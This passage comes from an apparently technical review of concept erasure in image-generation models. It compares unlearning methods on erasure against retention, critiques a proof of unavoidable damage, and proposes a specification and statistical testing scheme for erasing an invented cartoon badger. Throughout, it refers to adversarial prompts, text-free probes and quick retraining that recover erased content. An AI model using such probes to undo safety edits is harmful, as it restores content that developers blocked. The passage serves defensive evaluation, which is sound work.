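A developer might want a model to keep every component concept and combine them freely, but be unable to produce one particular combination. These goals contradict one another, because a model that can draw children, drinking and wine, and can combine anything it can draw, can draw a child drinking wine.

Weakening the parts instead would leave a model that isn't much use. Under Okawa and colleagues' multiplicative rule, a model that gets each of two parts right 90% of the time gets the combination right 81% of the time. If both parts were weakened equally, each would have to fall to 10% to bring the combination down to 1%. A model asked for a child would then draw one in only one picture out of ten.

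Developers don't need a model to combine concepts completely freely, so they could let it learn an exception. Nothing in how these networks work seems to rule this out. They already have many accidental exceptions, such as Stable Diffusion's failure to recolour pandas, and COGFD's results with objects and styles suggest that training can create one deliberately. Nie and colleagues' sample pictures include "a mouse in Disney style" that no longer resembles Mickey Mouse.

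The contradiction is real but easy to resolve in theory. In practice, the exception has to cover every way of asking for the forbidden picture without affecting anything else.

### How far an exception carries

The language model's graph for "kids drink wine" has seven terms for the child, six for drinking and seven for the wine, counting the original words. That makes 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 paraphrases, without including other drinks such as beer, settings such as a birthday party, or other languages. No developer will list every paraphrase, so the exception has to extend to phrasings that were not in the training data.

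Erasure spreads to some extent from a description to the name of the thing described. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase the phrase "a famous landmark of Paris", then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 pictures on average, about half the 79 before the edit.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a longer list by varying the number of synonyms for the sexual content they were erasing and leaving the rest of the closed-form edit unchanged. The middle columns show the percentage of pictures that NudeNet flagged.

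| Synonyms in training | Sexual I2P prompts | Adversarial prompts | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.87 | 57.38 | 30.99 |
| 5 | 14.61 | 30.87 | 30.87 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 9.79 | 30.69 |
| 50 | 5.80 | 7.46 | 30.06 |

Using 20 synonyms worked far better than using one, even against prompts that weren't on the list. Going from 20 to 50 hardly helped and worsened the result in the last column more than all the earlier increases combined. The variety of sentences also mattered. With one sentence template instead of 15, the I2P figure was 25.03%. A second stage of training, which changes the early denoising steps, brought it down to 1.29%.

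These figures are encouraging for nudity, but they may not carry over to underage drinking. Pictures of nudity all have some anatomy in common, and the model may represent that anatomy similarly however the prompt is worded. Pictures of a toddler with a cocktail and a teenager with a beer have much less in common.

Xiang and colleagues define the exception with pictures instead of words. For nudity, they took 109 nude images and painted clothes onto each, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Let $z_t = a_t z + b_t \epsilon$ be the noisy latent of a nude image, where $z$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the amounts of each. If $z'$ is the latent of the clothed version, the edited model learns to predict

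$$\epsilon' = \frac{z_t - a_t z'}{b_t}.$$

This target is the noise the model would have to predict in $z_t$ to recover the clothed picture. Training uses the same target with the prompt and with an empty prompt, so the exception depends less on how the request is worded.

The results depend on the test used. None of seven attacks recovered nudity in more than 0.1% of cases on Xiang and colleagues' own test. When NudeNet was used with a threshold of 0.45, one attack succeeded 30.5% of the time, and three earlier methods resisted that attack better. A probe that uses no text succeeded 19.5% of the time according to NudeNet, compared with at least 73.7% for every earlier method in the comparison. False alarms may inflate all the NudeNet figures, but the gap on the text-free probe is large.

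Pairs of pictures might suit combinations better than lists of words do. A picture of a child with a glass of wine, paired with one of the same child with a glass of juice, shows both what the model should unlearn and what it should keep. This is a guess, because Xiang and colleagues tested only Van Gogh's style, Taylor Swift and nudity in detail.

Someone would still have to choose the pairs, and the hard cases are those near the boundary between harmful and harmless. A picture of a family dinner where the parents drink wine and the child drinks milk contains a child, drinking and wine, so it satisfies Nie and colleagues' conjunction. HarmfulCmb contains only pictures that should disappear, so a model could get a perfect score on it even if it could no longer draw that dinner.

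## What is lost when the parts are weakened too?

A developer who can't list every way of asking for a forbidden picture can erase more than the target to be safe. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the methods that best resisted the probes also did the most damage to other concepts. Thorough erasure may always cause such damage, or these methods may just be imprecise. Several groups have now measured the damage in more detail, and one has tried to prove that some of it is unavoidable.

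### A green banana and a brown dog

Erasing nudity should make no difference to a picture of a green banana and a brown dog. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Erasure or Erosion?* for 17 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure on 200 I2P prompts, then gave the edited models harmless prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that scores how well pictures match the colours, positions and numbers in a prompt. The table shows some of the methods. AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts, and EraseDiff balances erasure against retention during training.

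| Method | Nudity gone (%) | Colours | Positions | Counting | Change in mean of all eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | – |
| SPM | 59.0 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | +0.4% |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | +1.2% |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.0% |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | −16.6% |
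| AdvUnlearn | 100 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | −36.6% |
| SalUn | 100 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | −48.2% |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | −83.7% |

Averaged over all 17 methods, the score for positions fell by 41%, for colours by 29% and for counting by 23%. The paper's abstract describes a "consistent trade-off" between erasure and composition, while the discussion calls the damage "neither uniform nor inevitable". The second description fits the table better, because ACE erased nudity almost completely with no change in its mean score, while MACE erased less and lost a sixth of its score.

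On a second benchmark, GenEval, the edited models could still draw the parts but had become worse at combining them. AdvUnlearn's model drew a single requested object correctly in 93.1% of pictures, slightly more than the unedited model's 92.5%. But it drew two requested objects together in only 19.9%, compared with 35.1% for the unedited model. ESD's model did so in 24.0%.

Small differences in these results mean little. The unedited model got only 3.3% of GenEval's position prompts right, so the 15% loss listed for ACE is a drop from 3.3% to 2.8%. RECE's score for shapes went up by 18.5%, and there is no obvious reason why erasing nudity would improve a model's handling of shapes. The losses after AdvUnlearn and SalUn are much too large to dismiss this way.

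Tests on COCO would again have missed much of the damage. AdvUnlearn raised the FID only from 17.87 to 18.48, although it halved the colour score. Komaei Koma and colleagues also rewrote the I2P prompts to remove the nudity, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". On these prompts, the match between prompt and picture fell by 64.5% after AdvUnlearn but by only 1.8% after UCE.

### Tigers after cats

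Detecting damage to related concepts requires a different test. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called EraseBench, which covers over 100 concepts, with more than ten prompts per concept and ten generated images per prompt. Each target comes with related concepts that the model should keep. If the target is "cat", then "kitten" and "tabby" should disappear but "tiger" and "cheetah" should stay. Other targets test similar artists (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader class (goldfish and koi) and words that often occur together (sun and moon).

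The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. The first two columns cover erased objects, where lower is better. The last three cover concepts that the edit should have left unchanged.

| Method | Target, by name | Target, by synonym | Lookalike objects | Similar artists | Partner in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
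| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE left the related concepts nearly intact, but it also left most of the target. Among the other four methods, those that erased objects more thoroughly did almost no extra damage to lookalikes. Receler let through less than half as many synonyms as ESD and did the same damage to lookalikes, so some of ESD's damage was unnecessary for the erasure it achieved. Artists' styles were more easily damaged, and Receler cut recognition of similar artists by two thirds.

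Amara and colleagues conclude that these methods aren't ready for use. Their setup may have made some methods look worse, because it mapped the target to an empty prompt whenever a method needed a substitute. Bui and colleagues found that a closely related substitute does less damage.

### The argument for an unavoidable loss

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that thorough erasure must disturb related concepts, whatever the method. For each prompt $p$, they take the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network, halfway through the denoising, and average it over the whole picture. This gives a list of numbers $\Phi(p)$, which can be treated as a point in space. The *activation region* $R_c$ of a concept $c$ contains the points for all prompts whose pictures show that concept.

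Regions can overlap. Thicken each one by a small radius $\rho$, so that nearby points count as inside. The *entanglement coefficient* of a target $u$ is then the share of its thickened region that other concepts' regions also cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}.$$

$\kappa$ ranges from 0, when the target shares none of its region with related concepts, to 1, when it shares all of it. Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues ran 50 prompts per concept and counted how many of the target's points lay close to a point from a related concept. Two points counted as close if they were no further apart than the target's own points typically are. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimated $\kappa$ was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

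An erasure is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if the edited model draws the target with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt. The preservation error $\gamma$ limits how far, on average, the edit moves the points for prompts about other concepts. The argument has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target. Afterwards it does so with probability $\varepsilon$ or less, so the probability has dropped by at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
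2. Assume that moving a point by a distance $d$ changes the probability of the target by at most $L \times d$, for some constant $L$. Every point in the target's region must then have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
3. Some prompts about other concepts have points in the shared part of the region, and the edit moves those too. Assume that such prompts make up at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts.

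The average movement is therefore at least the share from step 3 multiplied by the distance from step 2:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Suppose that $\kappa = 0.4$ for an invented target and that $L = 0.1$. To bring the target down to 5% of pictures for every prompt, an edit must move the target's points by at least 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5 units. If 40% of the other prompts move as well, the average movement is at least 0.4 × 9.5 = 3.8. Bringing the target down to only 50% would lower this minimum to 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Both minimums would double if the target shared twice as much of its region, and only a target with no overlap could be erased without moving anything else.

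### Where the proof is weak

Wang and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption in step 2 by making small and large changes to prompts. The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. These tests used only the unedited model, but the proof compares a model before and after an edit.

Step 3 is a bigger problem. $\kappa$ measures how much of the *target's* region other concepts share, but the proof depends on the share of *other* prompts that land there, which can be a very different number. Every picture of a labrador shows a dog, so the labrador's region lies entirely inside the dog's region and $\kappa$ is 1. The assumption would then require every prompt about anything else, such as a teapot, to land in the labrador's region. A weaker bound still holds. If $q$ is the actual share of other prompts that land in the overlap, the average movement is at least $q(1-\varepsilon)/L$,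 but $q$ may be tiny.

The same difficulty applies to harmful combinations. A picture of a child drinking wine always shows a child, so its $\kappa$ is also 1, and the published bound predicts the largest possible disturbance. Yet after COGFD erased a pairing such as a cat in sketch style, the model could still mostly generate cats in other styles.

The bound also concerns movement inside the network, not damage to pictures. The smoothness assumption limits how much a picture can change when its point moves, but it doesn't require the picture to change. A model retrained from scratch without horses would probably have very different internal numbers for "donkey" but could still draw excellent donkeys.

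Wang and colleagues measured both quantities, and their results show that the two are only loosely connected. "Kept" is the accuracy on related concepts as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

| Method | Castle: movement | Castle: kept | Dog: movement | Dog: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 128.4 | 83.0 | 235.4 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71.6 | 83.1 | 123.7 | 63.1 |
| STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0 | 257.0 | 1.8 |

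When the target was "dog", ESD moved the related concepts almost as far as STEREO did, but ESD preserved nearly all of them while STEREO destroyed nearly all of them. When the target was "castle", STEREO moved the related concepts less than ESD did but damaged them far more. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect some disturbance from thorough erasure, but it doesn't establish that images of any related concept, such as a donkey, must get worse.

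### Thirteen methods and a few labradors

The experiments can still show a trade-off that the theorem does not prove. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They used prompts that name the target and prompts that only suggest it, such as a jockey at a racetrack for "horse". The table gives average percentages for six of the methods. SEOT, like SLD, works during generation.

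| Method | Target gone when named | Target returns from context | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

None of the thirteen methods averaged both more than 90% in the first column and more than 80% in the last. All but STEREO kept more than 85% of unrelated concepts, so the damage tended to stay close to the target.

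The list of related concepts makes the trade-off look harsher than it is. For "dog" the list consists of puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, and for "horse" it includes mares, stallions, foals and ponies. Someone who erases dogs presumably wants labradors erased too, and in Saha and colleagues' benchmark a surviving labrador would count as a failure of the erasure. By that standard, STEREO's 1.8% for dogs is close to perfect and ESD's 93.5% is terrible, though STEREO also lost a third of the unrelated concepts, which is undesirable by any standard. The classifier adds to the confusion because "labrador" is one of the 65 labels it chooses from, so a model that draws a labrador when prompted for "a dog" can pass as having erased dogs.

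Some of the overlap is with animals other than horses. Points for donkeys covered 41% of the horse's region and points for zebras 30%, compared with 78% for mares. A test that kept only donkeys, zebras and mules on the list would be a much better measure of what else a model loses when horses are erased.

The coefficient predicts STEREO's damage well, as that damage rises steadily from castles to dogs. It does not predict the damage from ESD, which kept more of the related concepts for dogs than for any other target. On five further targets, the average share of related concepts that four methods kept fell only from 65.0% for snakes ($\kappa$ = 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (0.83). The estimate of the coefficient also depends on the denoising step at which it is made. For castles, it is 0.27 halfway through denoising but 0.77 at the tenth step of 50.

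Wang and colleagues propose using $\kappa$ to identify in advance which concepts a developer can erase cleanly. They point to three successes, all on the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$. But after ESD erased "snake", prompts that only suggested a snake produced one 6.8% of the time, up from 6.0% before the edit. After SEOT erased "castle", prompts that only suggested a castle produced one 6.5% of the time, down from 9.5%. Only AdvUnlearn's erasure of "castle" looks clean on both measures, with a return rate of 1.0% and 83.1% of the related buildings intact.

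$\kappa$ couldn't be estimated usefully on FLUX, where even aeroplanes and teapots appeared to overlap almost completely. ESD still damaged related concepts there. It erased 78% of dogs and kept 35.6% of the related concepts, compared with 96.9% of unrelated ones.

### Trying to erase less

If the damage comes from changing too much, a method could try to change only what matters. *CoreUnlearn* starts from the difference that the target's name makes to the model's prediction, which is the bracketed term in the guidance formula. It trains a small network to split this difference into four parts, according to whether they change with the starting noise and whether they change with the text. These parts are not component concepts like a cape or a pair of tights.

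To teach the network this split, the method creates one version of the difference with new noise and another with a slightly altered text embedding, then swaps parts between versions. If a part doesn't depend on the noise, swapping it between two noise versions should not change the reconstruction. The part that depends on the text but not the noise should carry the concept, so the edit pushes this part away from its original value, by at most 3% of the size of the whole difference.

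On ten easily recognised objects, the classifier found the erased object in 9.4% of pictures and the other nine in 87.8%, compared with 90.5% for both before the edit. UCE erased more thoroughly (1.9%) but preserved the other objects less well (76.8%). For nudity, NudeNet found 227 exposed body parts, down from 815, and accuracy on ordinary objects fell from 54.9% to 53.6%. Doubling the permitted push lowered the count to 80 and the accuracy to 52.1%, so the trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving others also appears within a single method.

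None of this contradicts the bound, which applies to edits that hold for every prompt. *CoreUnlearn* acknowledges that its models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The objects it kept, such as parachutes and French horns, are also not closely related to one another.

A side result shows that some older methods did avoidable damage. The researchers added a simple term to seven older methods to keep the model's prediction for an empty prompt from changing. Both erasure and retention improved for three of them. With Kumari and colleagues' method, for example, the erased object's rate fell from 12.4% to 7.2% and the accuracy for other objects rose from 75.7% to 82.9%.

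*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRuST, a method that edits only a small set of neurons in the cross-attention layers. SalUn is similar but chooses its weights once, at the start. Mansi and colleagues found that the relevant neurons change during training, so TRuST chooses again at each step, selecting the neurons that most affect how well the picture matches the prompt, as measured by CLIP. TRuST is designed for combinations, such as a child drinking beer, as well as for single concepts.

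They report that attacks succeeded up to 14 times less often than with earlier methods, and that FID changed by only 0.016. These results are impressive, though the 14-fold reduction is the best case. When Wang and colleagues tested TRuST on their five targets, it removed 94.2% of them when named and kept 76.4% of the related concepts. This was among the best balances in their study, but it did not exceed both of their thresholds. Like *CoreUnlearn*, TRuST shows that a more selective edit can reduce the damage, but whether anything can eliminate it remains an open question.

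### What any method has to give up

Some losses follow from the request itself. A developer who erases horses in every form also gives up mares, cavalry charges and most pictures of jockeys at work, because all of these include horses. It would be odd to call this damage. No algorithm can avoid it, and the developer can only reduce the loss by choosing a narrower target.

Other losses are clearly specific to particular methods. When the prompt named castles, AdvUnlearn erased them as completely as STEREO did, and it kept more than twice as many of the related buildings. After Komaei Koma and colleagues used EraseDiff to erase nudity, the model could barely draw anything. But EraseDiff kept about 96% of unrelated concepts in Wang and colleagues' tests on objects, so the collapse may be due to the target or the settings. The damage that erasing nudity does to colours and counting also looks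 avoidable, since ACE removed nearly all the nudity on ordinary prompts without causing that damage. Nobody has shown that an edit could do the same under determined attack.

Donkeys are the difficult case because a developer who erases horses has good reason to keep them, but the model represents the two animals partly in the same way. No published method has erased horses against all the known probes without affecting donkeys. The proof doesn't rule this out, though, and a model trained without horses could probably resist those probes and still generate donkeys normally.

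## How should a concept be specified and tested before anyone says it is gone?

Whether a model should still generate labradors after "dog" is erased depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Pictures alone can't show this, so it would help if developers wrote it down before editing the model.

### A specification for Captain Tansy

Suppose a television company owns Captain Tansy, an invented cartoon badger with teal fur. She wears a yellow raincoat with a white spiral on the chest, and a saucepan as a helmet. An image generator has learned to draw her, and the company asks its developer to stop this. A specification might look like this:

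| Entry | Captain Tansy |
|---|---|
| Reason for the erasure | The company doesn't want strangers making new pictures of her |
| What must disappear | Any picture of a badger with at least two of these features: teal fur, a saucepan worn as a helmet, a raincoat with a spiral |
| What must stay | Other badgers, including cartoon ones; other cartoon captains; tansy, the yellow flower |
| Component concepts | Badger, teal, saucepan, raincoat, spiral |
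| Forbidden combinations | A badger with any two of the three features, or all three |
| Who has access, and how | The public, by typing prompts on a website; no uploaded pictures and no access to the weights |
| Who judges | Three people who see the picture but not the prompt; the majority decides |

The two-feature rule is arbitrary, but two people applying it will usually agree, whereas they would not usually agree on what "looks like Captain Tansy". The rule will still give some odd results, so the specification also needs rulings on borderline cases.

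| Picture | Ruling | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch of a badger with the saucepan and the spiral | Erase | Two features, even without colour |
| Teal badger in a plain raincoat | Keep | One feature |
| Wild badger with its head stuck in a saucepan | Keep | At most one feature |
| Tansy on a lunchbox in the background | Erase | The rule has no minimum size |
| Child in a Tansy costume | Keep | Not a badger, and the company sells the costumes |
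| Rabbit with the saucepan and the spiral raincoat | Keep | Not a badger, though the company may disagree |

Before the test, the company and the developer should settle whether the rabbit counts as an example of the concept, even if they argue about it for weeks, because afterwards each will know which ruling makes the result look better.

A forbidden combination should include the relation between its parts. *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Babu and colleagues, 2026) defines unsafe combinations as an object, a relation and another object, such as child, drinking, wine. This combination doesn't cover a family dinner where only the parents drink the wine, although Nie and colleagues' conjunction does. Similarly, "badger wearing saucepan" doesn't cover a badger sitting in a saucepan.

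The retention test should include the pictures ruled "keep". If the developer tests only ordinary badgers and ordinary saucepans, a model that can no longer draw a badger in any hat will still pass.

A user can also describe Tansy completely, as a teal badger with a spiral raincoat and a saucepan on its head. The resulting picture still counts as a failure under this specification, even if a model never trained on Tansy could draw it, because the company objects to the pictures themselves.

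The access entry determines which probes matter. Users of this website can't fit an artificial word or retrain the model. If the developer released the weights, the tests would have to include brief retraining, which took Liu and Zhang less than seven minutes per object. The developer should also record the sampler, the guidance scale and the number of steps, since Lu and colleagues found that changing only the sampler could bring a target back. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a public leaderboard that records such settings and compares methods on nine shared measures.

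### Using siblings to mark the boundary

Writing the list of things to keep is tedious, and people forget items. *SELECT* automates part of it with what it calls sibling exclusive concepts. A sibling belongs to the same broader category as the target but has different defining features. For example, a dachshund is a sibling of a corgi. The method uses one sibling as the substitute for the target and constrains the edit to preserve several others.

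The language model DeepSeek proposes the siblings. A second language model, BERT, then fills in blanks in sentences such as "When thinking about corgis, people also think about ...". For a list of words associated with the target $c$, the method averages the probabilities that BERT gives them after the target's name, $S(c)$, and after a candidate's name, $S(a)$. The ratio

$$U = \frac{S(a)}{S(c)}$$

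is high when the candidate calls up the same associations as the target. If the average is 0.02 for "corgi" and 0.005 for "dachshund", $U$ is 0.25. The method keeps the candidates with the lowest ratios, since a substitute with the same associations may bring the target back.

The last step is to put each remaining candidate into prompts written for the target and measure perplexity, which is higher when a sentence is less likely under a language model. The candidate with the lowest perplexity becomes the substitute, and the runners-up become the concepts to preserve. For corgis, the substitute was a dachshund and the preserved concepts were poodles, beagles, basset hounds, chihuahuas and pugs.

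The researchers tested this on nine targets with SPEED, a closed-form method, and compared it with two fixed substitutes. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher in the others.

| Substitute | Target, by name | Target, by synonym | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
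| "Ground" | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Chosen sibling | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

The sibling erased the target much more effectively and did slightly less damage. But the versions with fixed substitutes also preserved a different, random list of concepts, so the last two columns don't show the effect of the substitute alone. Some failures also don't show up in the averages. The edited model never drew a garbage truck when asked for one by name, but it drew one in 22% of pictures when the prompt used a synonym.

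In a separate experiment on ten targets, the researchers changed only the substitute. Sibling substitutes suppressed the target more than generic ones did and damaged its neighbours slightly less. Unrelated substitutes suppressed it most, but did about twice as much damage to neighbours as siblings did.

The siblings are a useful first draft of a specification's list of things to keep, but they don't help much with borderline cases. The preserved siblings of Spider-Man were Iron Man, Superman, Wonder Woman, the Flash and Aquaman, and few people would confuse any of them with Spider-Man. Pictures of children in Spider-Man costumes are harder to judge, and they aren't on the list. The substitute was Batman, so the edit trains the model to answer a request for one company's character with another company's.

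Neither of the two scores in *SELECT* tests whether a sibling has different defining features, although the paper presents them as a check on DeepSeek's judgement. DeepSeek makes that judgement when it follows the instructions for proposing candidates. A language model also chose the neighbours for the test, so a neighbour that language models tend to overlook could be missing from both lists. BERT measures associations between words, not pictures, and it would have no information about Captain Tansy.

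The method also chooses siblings for one target at a time. When a developer erases 100 celebrities, a sibling chosen for one may be another celebrity being erased. In the tests on celebrities and artists, the researchers therefore used a fixed list of things to preserve, so those tests don't measure how well the method preserves siblings.

### Features that belong only to the target

In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the test instead of the edit. Their tool prompts the language model three times for ten concepts near the target, then merges and shuffles the answers. It prompts the language model three more times to sort these concepts by relevance, and keeps the ten with the best average rank. To measure the damage to each concept, the tool compares 30 pictures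 from the original image model with 30 from the edited one.

Yeats and colleagues erased "Formula 1 car" and checked whether the concepts that a Llama model ranked closest to it had changed most. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect match. After erasure with ESD, the correlation was −0.13 when a small Llama model did the ranking, −0.57 with a larger one and −0.67 with the largest. After erasure with Receler, the figures were −0.36, −0.64 and −0.64. They conclude that the rankings match the damage well. But with ten concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the six does, and all six concern the same erased concept.

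The tool also writes misspellings and descriptions that avoid the target's name. After ESD erased Mickey Mouse, CLIP labeled none of the pictures made with the plain name as "Mickey Mouse". Every prompt from the tool raised that rate above zero, half of them by around 30 percentage points. But CLIP's only options were Mickey Mouse and ten similar concepts, so a picture of a vaguely mouse-like character could count as Mickey.

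A later paper from the same group, *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge* (Mahan, Yeats and colleagues, proceedings of CVPR's Machine Unlearning for Vision workshop, 2026), presents a new version of the method. The language model sorts related concepts into several lists, including broader categories, siblings, examples of the target, and things that often appear with it. It also lists the target's attributes and tries to identify those unique to it.

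To do this, it first checks whether the attribute is part of the target, then goes through up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attribute exists only because of the target or belongs only to the target. A single "yes" classifies the attribute as unique, so mistakes are fairly likely. If the language model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the five questions, it would classify 23% of shared attributes as unique.

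For Star Wars, the tool lists lightsabers, Darth Vader and R2-D2 as unique, and robots, spaceships and space battles as shared. This division is sensible for a specification because a model that has unlearned Star Wars should lose the first group and keep the second. Mahan and colleagues test erased models by prompting them for the unique attributes. They also made versions of ESD and Receler that erase those attributes and preserve the siblings.

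For Mickey Mouse, the tool found ten shared attributes, including ears, gloves and a nose, and no unique ones. Each answer is reasonable, because many characters have ears. But most people recognise Mickey by the shape and arrangement of ordinary parts, which a list of single attributes misses, as it would for Captain Tansy. The tool works better for fictional worlds full of things with their own names than for characters made from ordinary parts.

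Prompts based on a concept's unique attributes also need to be checked for the concept's name. Eight of the twelve example prompts for Harry Potter contain the words "Harry Potter", so success with those eight would not show that the model responds to descriptions alone.

Mahan and colleagues also tested language models. Preserving siblings protected other related knowledge, but when they used negative preference optimization on an eight-billion-parameter model, it also made the model forget the target less well. They acknowledge that no list can include every related concept, and that specialised targets may need a stronger language model or some examples. A developer could give the tool a description of Captain Tansy, but would then have written much of the specification already.

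Researchers often use language models to judge the results too, as Pham and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* calibrates its automatic judges against human evaluations, which seems a sensible minimum. People should also approve the lists in a specification, since an item missing from them will probably never be judged.

### What 300 clean pictures show

Suppose the developer generates 300 pictures from prompts about Captain Tansy, and she appears in none of them. If the model draws her in a share $p$ of such pictures, the chance that $n$ independent pictures are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

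$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With $n = 300$, the upper limit is close to 1%. If users make a million similar requests, a model that passed this test could still produce about 10,000 pictures of her. The developer would need 30,000 clean pictures to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

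These limits have 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends a formula that allows other levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 300 clean pictures give a limit of about 1.5%.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If all 300 prompts named Captain Tansy, the result doesn't cover prompts that describe the character without the name. The pictures must also be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the developer used ten prompts with 30 random seeds each, and each prompt either always produces Tansy or never does. The test then has ten independent results, not 300, and up to 26% of similar prompts could still produce Tansy.

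Moon and colleagues repeated their tests on unsafe content five times with different seeds, and the standard deviation stayed below 3%. This suggests that the generator's randomness had little effect on the results, but changing the seeds can't show how the model would respond to untested prompts.

### Testing every combination

The number of tests grows quickly when the developer wants to check combinations. Twenty component concepts make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. At 300 pictures per triple, testing all the triples takes 342,000 pictures, assuming one relation per triple and one style. If all twenty components were objects and there were five relations to test, pairs alone would give 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 cases, counting each order separately because a badger on a saucepan differs from a saucepan on a badger.

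Even if all 342,000 pictures were clean, 300 for each of the 1,140 triples, the developer could not be 95% confident that every triple's true rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% for every triple, each would still have about a 5% chance of a clean result, so around 56 would look clean by luck. To be 95% confident about all the triples together, the developer has to divide the 5% allowance for error among them, which raises the upper limit on each triple's rate from 1% to about 3.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 1,000 pictures per triple, or 1.14 million in all.

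A developer could test a random selection instead. Moon and colleagues do something similar when they build prompts from a few attributes at a time, such as injury, pain and brawl. One picture from each of 300 randomly chosen triples gives a fair estimate of the average rate. But if exactly one triple always produces the target, this test has a 74% chance of missing it. The developer should therefore test the most likely combinations thoroughly, such as the badger with the saucepan and the spiral, and sample the rest.

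### When the detector misses some

So far, a person has recognised every picture of Captain Tansy, but an automatic detector will miss some. If the detector finds a share $s$ of the pictures that show her and flags none of $n$ pictures, the upper limit on how often the model produces her becomes about $3/(ns)$. For 300 pictures, a detector that finds 60% of them raises the limit from 1% to about 1.7%, and one that finds 10% raises it to 10%.

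False alarms push the other way. Let $f$ be the share of other pictures that the detector wrongly flags, and $q$ the share of all pictures that it flags. Then

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the detector finds 60% of Tansies, wrongly flags 2% of other pictures, and flags 24 of 300 pictures (8%) in the test. The estimated true rate is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 10%.

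In both formulas, $s$ and $f$ must be the values for pictures from the *edited* model, which can be much worse than those for ordinary pictures. *EMMA* compares classifiers with human labels. Its score is the number of objects that both the classifier and the people listed, divided by the number that either listed. If people see a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the classifier adds a suitcase, the score is 3/4. The best classifier's score fell from 0.970 on ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures to 0.678 on pictures from erased models, and another's fell from 1.000 to 0.368. These scores combine misses and false alarms, so a developer can't use them as $s$.

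Measuring $s$ directly is hard after a good erasure, because the edited model produces few pictures of Tansy to test the detector on. The developer could collect some from a half-finished edit or from successful probes and have people label them. If there are only a few hundred pictures to check, it is easier to have people look at them all.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to an erasure paper that reports zero hits.

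### Five claims and their evidence

"We removed Captain Tansy" could mean at least five things. The table lists what is needed to support each claim and what could still go wrong if the claim were true.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
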